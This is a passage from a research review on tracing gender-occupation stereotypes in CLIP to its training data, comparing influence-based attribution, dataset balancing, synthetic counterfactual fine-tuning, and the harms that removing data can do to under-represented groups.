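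The two roles can also have opposite effects. If the surgeon were a woman, moving along $v$ would raise her photograph's score with "a nurse" by 1. Matching her with "a surgeon" pushes her photograph away from the nurse caption, so the positive role contributes $-0.26$. But her caption is still a negative for the other woman's photograph, and this negative role contributes $+0.23$. A method that ignores the negative role would count the pair as clear evidence against the stereotype, although the two effects nearly cancel.

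### Adding up scores by website or caption pattern

A list of individual scores for hundreds of millions of pairs is hard to interpret. One could instead add up the scores of all pairs from one website, or of all pairs whose captions match a pattern such as "nurse" followed by a female pronoun. Brunet and colleagues suggest a similar analysis for text, using information such as a document's author.

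Adding up scores also reduces random error. Suppose each score has an independent error ten times the pair's true effect. For 10,000 pairs with similar effects, the error in the total would be a tenth of the total effect. Errors that all point the same way, such as those from leaving out the negative role, would not average out.

A large website can have a high total influence because it supplies many ordinary image-caption pairs, while a small one can have a high average influence per pair because its captions are unusually stereotyped. The total is more useful for predicting the effect of leaving out the whole website, and the average is more useful for finding a small set of pairs to inspect.

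Summing influence scores over image-caption pairs assumes that the pairs act independently. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds a term for every two examples in a group to account for overlapping effects, and reports substantially better group attribution than earlier influence methods. This correction could matter a great deal for websites that repeat near-identical captions, because a simple sum can badly underestimate the effect of removing many copies.

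### The missing retraining test

Nobody appears to have published a study that scores CLIP's training pairs by their influence on a stereotype and checks the scores by retraining. Two recent papers come closest. *IFFair* (2025) adds up each training example's influence on the members of a social group and reweights the examples to make a classifier fairer, but does not cover CLIP. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) studies CLIP but traces the bias to components of the trained image encoder, not to training pairs.

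A first test could use CC3M, which Ki and Chung have already used for large removal experiments. One could score its pairs for several occupations, remove the few thousand with the highest scores and retrain with several seeds. As controls, one could remove the same number of pairs at random or by co-occurrence counts. Measuring related captions, such as "a caregiver" after removing pairs for "a nurse", would also help, because Brunet and colleagues' results show that a test can easily depend on a few words.

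### Balancing the training data

Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, changed the data without estimating influence. They used automatic labels for perceived gender and occupation, and gave each pair a weight $q$ between 0 and 1 that determines how likely it is to stay in the dataset. Let $s$ be 1 if a pair shows a given gender and 0 otherwise, let $y$ mark an occupation in the same way, and let $\pi$ be the desired share of that gender. The weights have to satisfy

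$$\big|\mathbb E[q(s-\pi)]\big|\le\varepsilon_R,\qquad \big|\mathbb E[q(s-\pi)y]\big|\le\varepsilon_D.$$

The first condition balances the dataset as a whole. The second brings each gender's share of, for example, the nurse pairs close to $\pi$. Satisfying both conditions removed about 10% of the data.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 models to compare two kinds of bias. *Representation bias* is a tendency to match images unrelated to gender, such as pictures of cars, with "man" more than "woman". It depended mainly on the data the model saw last, even if that was only the final tenth of training. *Association bias*, which links gender with occupations, changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that data came first or last. This suggests that CLIP learns occupational stereotypes from many examples throughout training, and that a short final round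 on balanced data will not remove them.

They also tried removing correlations between gender and related concepts such as "computer" and "briefcase". CLIP might link pilots with men, for instance, because cockpits resemble machines and other photographs show men with machines. Removing these correlations reduced representation bias, but association bias then fell by less, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

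The largest models in the study were SigLIP models trained on 10 billion examples. In the association test, a model is given images of one man and one woman and matches one of them to an occupation. The table gives the largest gap for any occupation, in percentage points, between how often the model matched it to the man and how often to the woman.

| Test images | Original data | Balanced data |
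|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

Balancing removed a tenth of the data but left 72–88% of the largest gap. This is moderately good evidence that the association does not come only from an excess of directly stereotyped pairs. It doesn't rule out a small set of highly influential pairs, because the algorithm selected pairs by labels that contain errors and miss indirect associations. In Brunet and colleagues' experiment, selecting documents by counts also had much less effect than selecting them by influence.

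The contrast with the 0.07% of newspaper articles may also reflect how common the words are. Thousands of captions shape how CLIP represents "nurse", so removing a few should change little, but a few dozen pairs could strongly affect how it represents an occupation that the captions rarely mention. Stereotypes about rare words should therefore be easier to trace to particular pairs.

Google later used the same balancing methods for SigLIP 2. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report that representation bias in one model size fell from 35.5% to 7.3%. Their fairness results do not include a test of gender and occupation, and differences in accuracy between income levels and world regions hardly changed. SigLIP 2 also has a different data mixture and additional training losses, so balancing may not explain the whole improvement.

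Broader changes in the data can help one group while harming another. *Data Matters Most* (2025) compared CLIP and OpenCLIP models of the same size, each trained on 400 million pairs. The models trained on LAION had less gender skew but more racial skew than those trained on OpenAI's private data. Although the models come from different training projects, the comparison suggests that measuring a single stereotype is not enough to judge a dataset.

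### Training on synthetic counterfactuals

Abdel Magid and colleagues added data instead of removing it. They had a language model write neutral captions about people in about 270 professions, including one about a nurse preparing medication in a patient's room. An image generator then created a scene for each caption. Another model repainted the visible parts of the person's body to vary gender, skin colour and body type, while the background and caption stayed the same. This produced about 100,000 images of professions, alongside a similar number of other images. They fine-tuned CLIP with its usual loss and a second loss that pulled different versions of the same scene together. Finally, they averaged the weights of the fine-tuned and original models to preserve more of CLIP's general ability.

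They report improvements of 40–66% in skew and a related ranking measure. These figures fit the larger of their two main models on FairFace, where the largest gender skew fell from 0.26 to 0.13 and the largest racial skew from 0.41 to 0.25. Improvements were smaller elsewhere, and on PATA, a set of photographs of people in everyday scenes, the smaller model's gender skew stayed at 0.19.

For the 20 most gender-biased professions, the average size of $f_c$ fell from 0.0145 to 0.00645. At $\tau=0.01$, the original gap multiplies the odds of a caption by about four, and the remaining gap by about two. ImageNet accuracy also fell, from 68% to 61% in the larger model and from 63% to 55% in the smaller one, a considerable loss for a general-purpose encoder.

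These results need not conflict with Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' finding that late training on balanced data has only a limited effect on association bias. The synthetic images provide a much more direct signal, since people of different appearance share the same scene and caption. New examples can counteract an association whether it came from a few pairs or millions, so the experiment provides little evidence about where the original bias came from. It does show that reducing a stereotype doesn't require finding the pairs that caused it.

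### Whether removal harms the groups concerned

Removing stereotyped pairs can discard many good photographs of the people it is meant to help. In the earlier example of 900 photographs of women nurses and 100 of men, deleting pairs to balance the two groups would remove 800 photographs of women. The model could become less biased but worse at recognising women at work.

Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Representation and Allocation Harms in Contrastive Learning*, show how this might happen. They trained image encoders with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 after removing 99% of the images in one class. When that class was cars, the average distance between car and truck embeddings fell to 78% of its value with balanced data. Deer similarly moved closer to horses. For such similar classes, the altered encoder lowered classification accuracy by about 8 to 15 percentage points,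 even when the classifier on top of it was trained on balanced data.

Maity and colleagues found a similar pattern in a contrastive text model trained on about 300,000 online biographies, which placed female attorneys closer to female paralegals than to male attorneys. This was not a controlled experiment, so the imbalance in the biographies may not be the only cause. The CIFAR-10 result is stronger evidence that proportions matter, because the images that remained in the dataset were unchanged. In both cases, an encoder can blur the distinction between groups even when no single example is wrong.

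Suppressing one group can also shift errors to another. In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) disabled the caption "a photo of a young woman" in a CLIP classifier that had three other age and gender labels. The classifier then tended to label young women as old women rather than as young men. They edited the classifier, not the training data, so this only suggests what might happen after removing training pairs.

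The objection is strongest for large deletions. Removing 99% of a class is far more severe than anything in *CLIP the Bias*, where removing 10% of the whole dataset produced no statistically significant change in how well models recognised men and women. The test could have missed small losses, though, and balancing did worsen image-text retrieval in models trained on minimally filtered data, which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues attribute to the loss of pictures of people. With better-filtered data and SigLIP, balancing slightly improved both retrieval and ImageNet accuracy.

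Routine pruning can reduce coverage too. On FACET, a dataset of annotated photographs of people, Slyman found that removing near-duplicates lowered the share of people not labelled masculine from 32.9% to 31.9%, while a fairness-aware version lowered it only to 32.3%. An influence-based method could add a similar safeguard by setting a minimum number of pairs to keep for each group and occupation.

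Influence scores could also help decide which examples to add. Pairs with strongly negative scores weaken the stereotype, so they show what kinds of examples to collect or give more weight. In the nursing example, adding 800 photographs of men who are nurses would balance the numbers without discarding any photographs of women.
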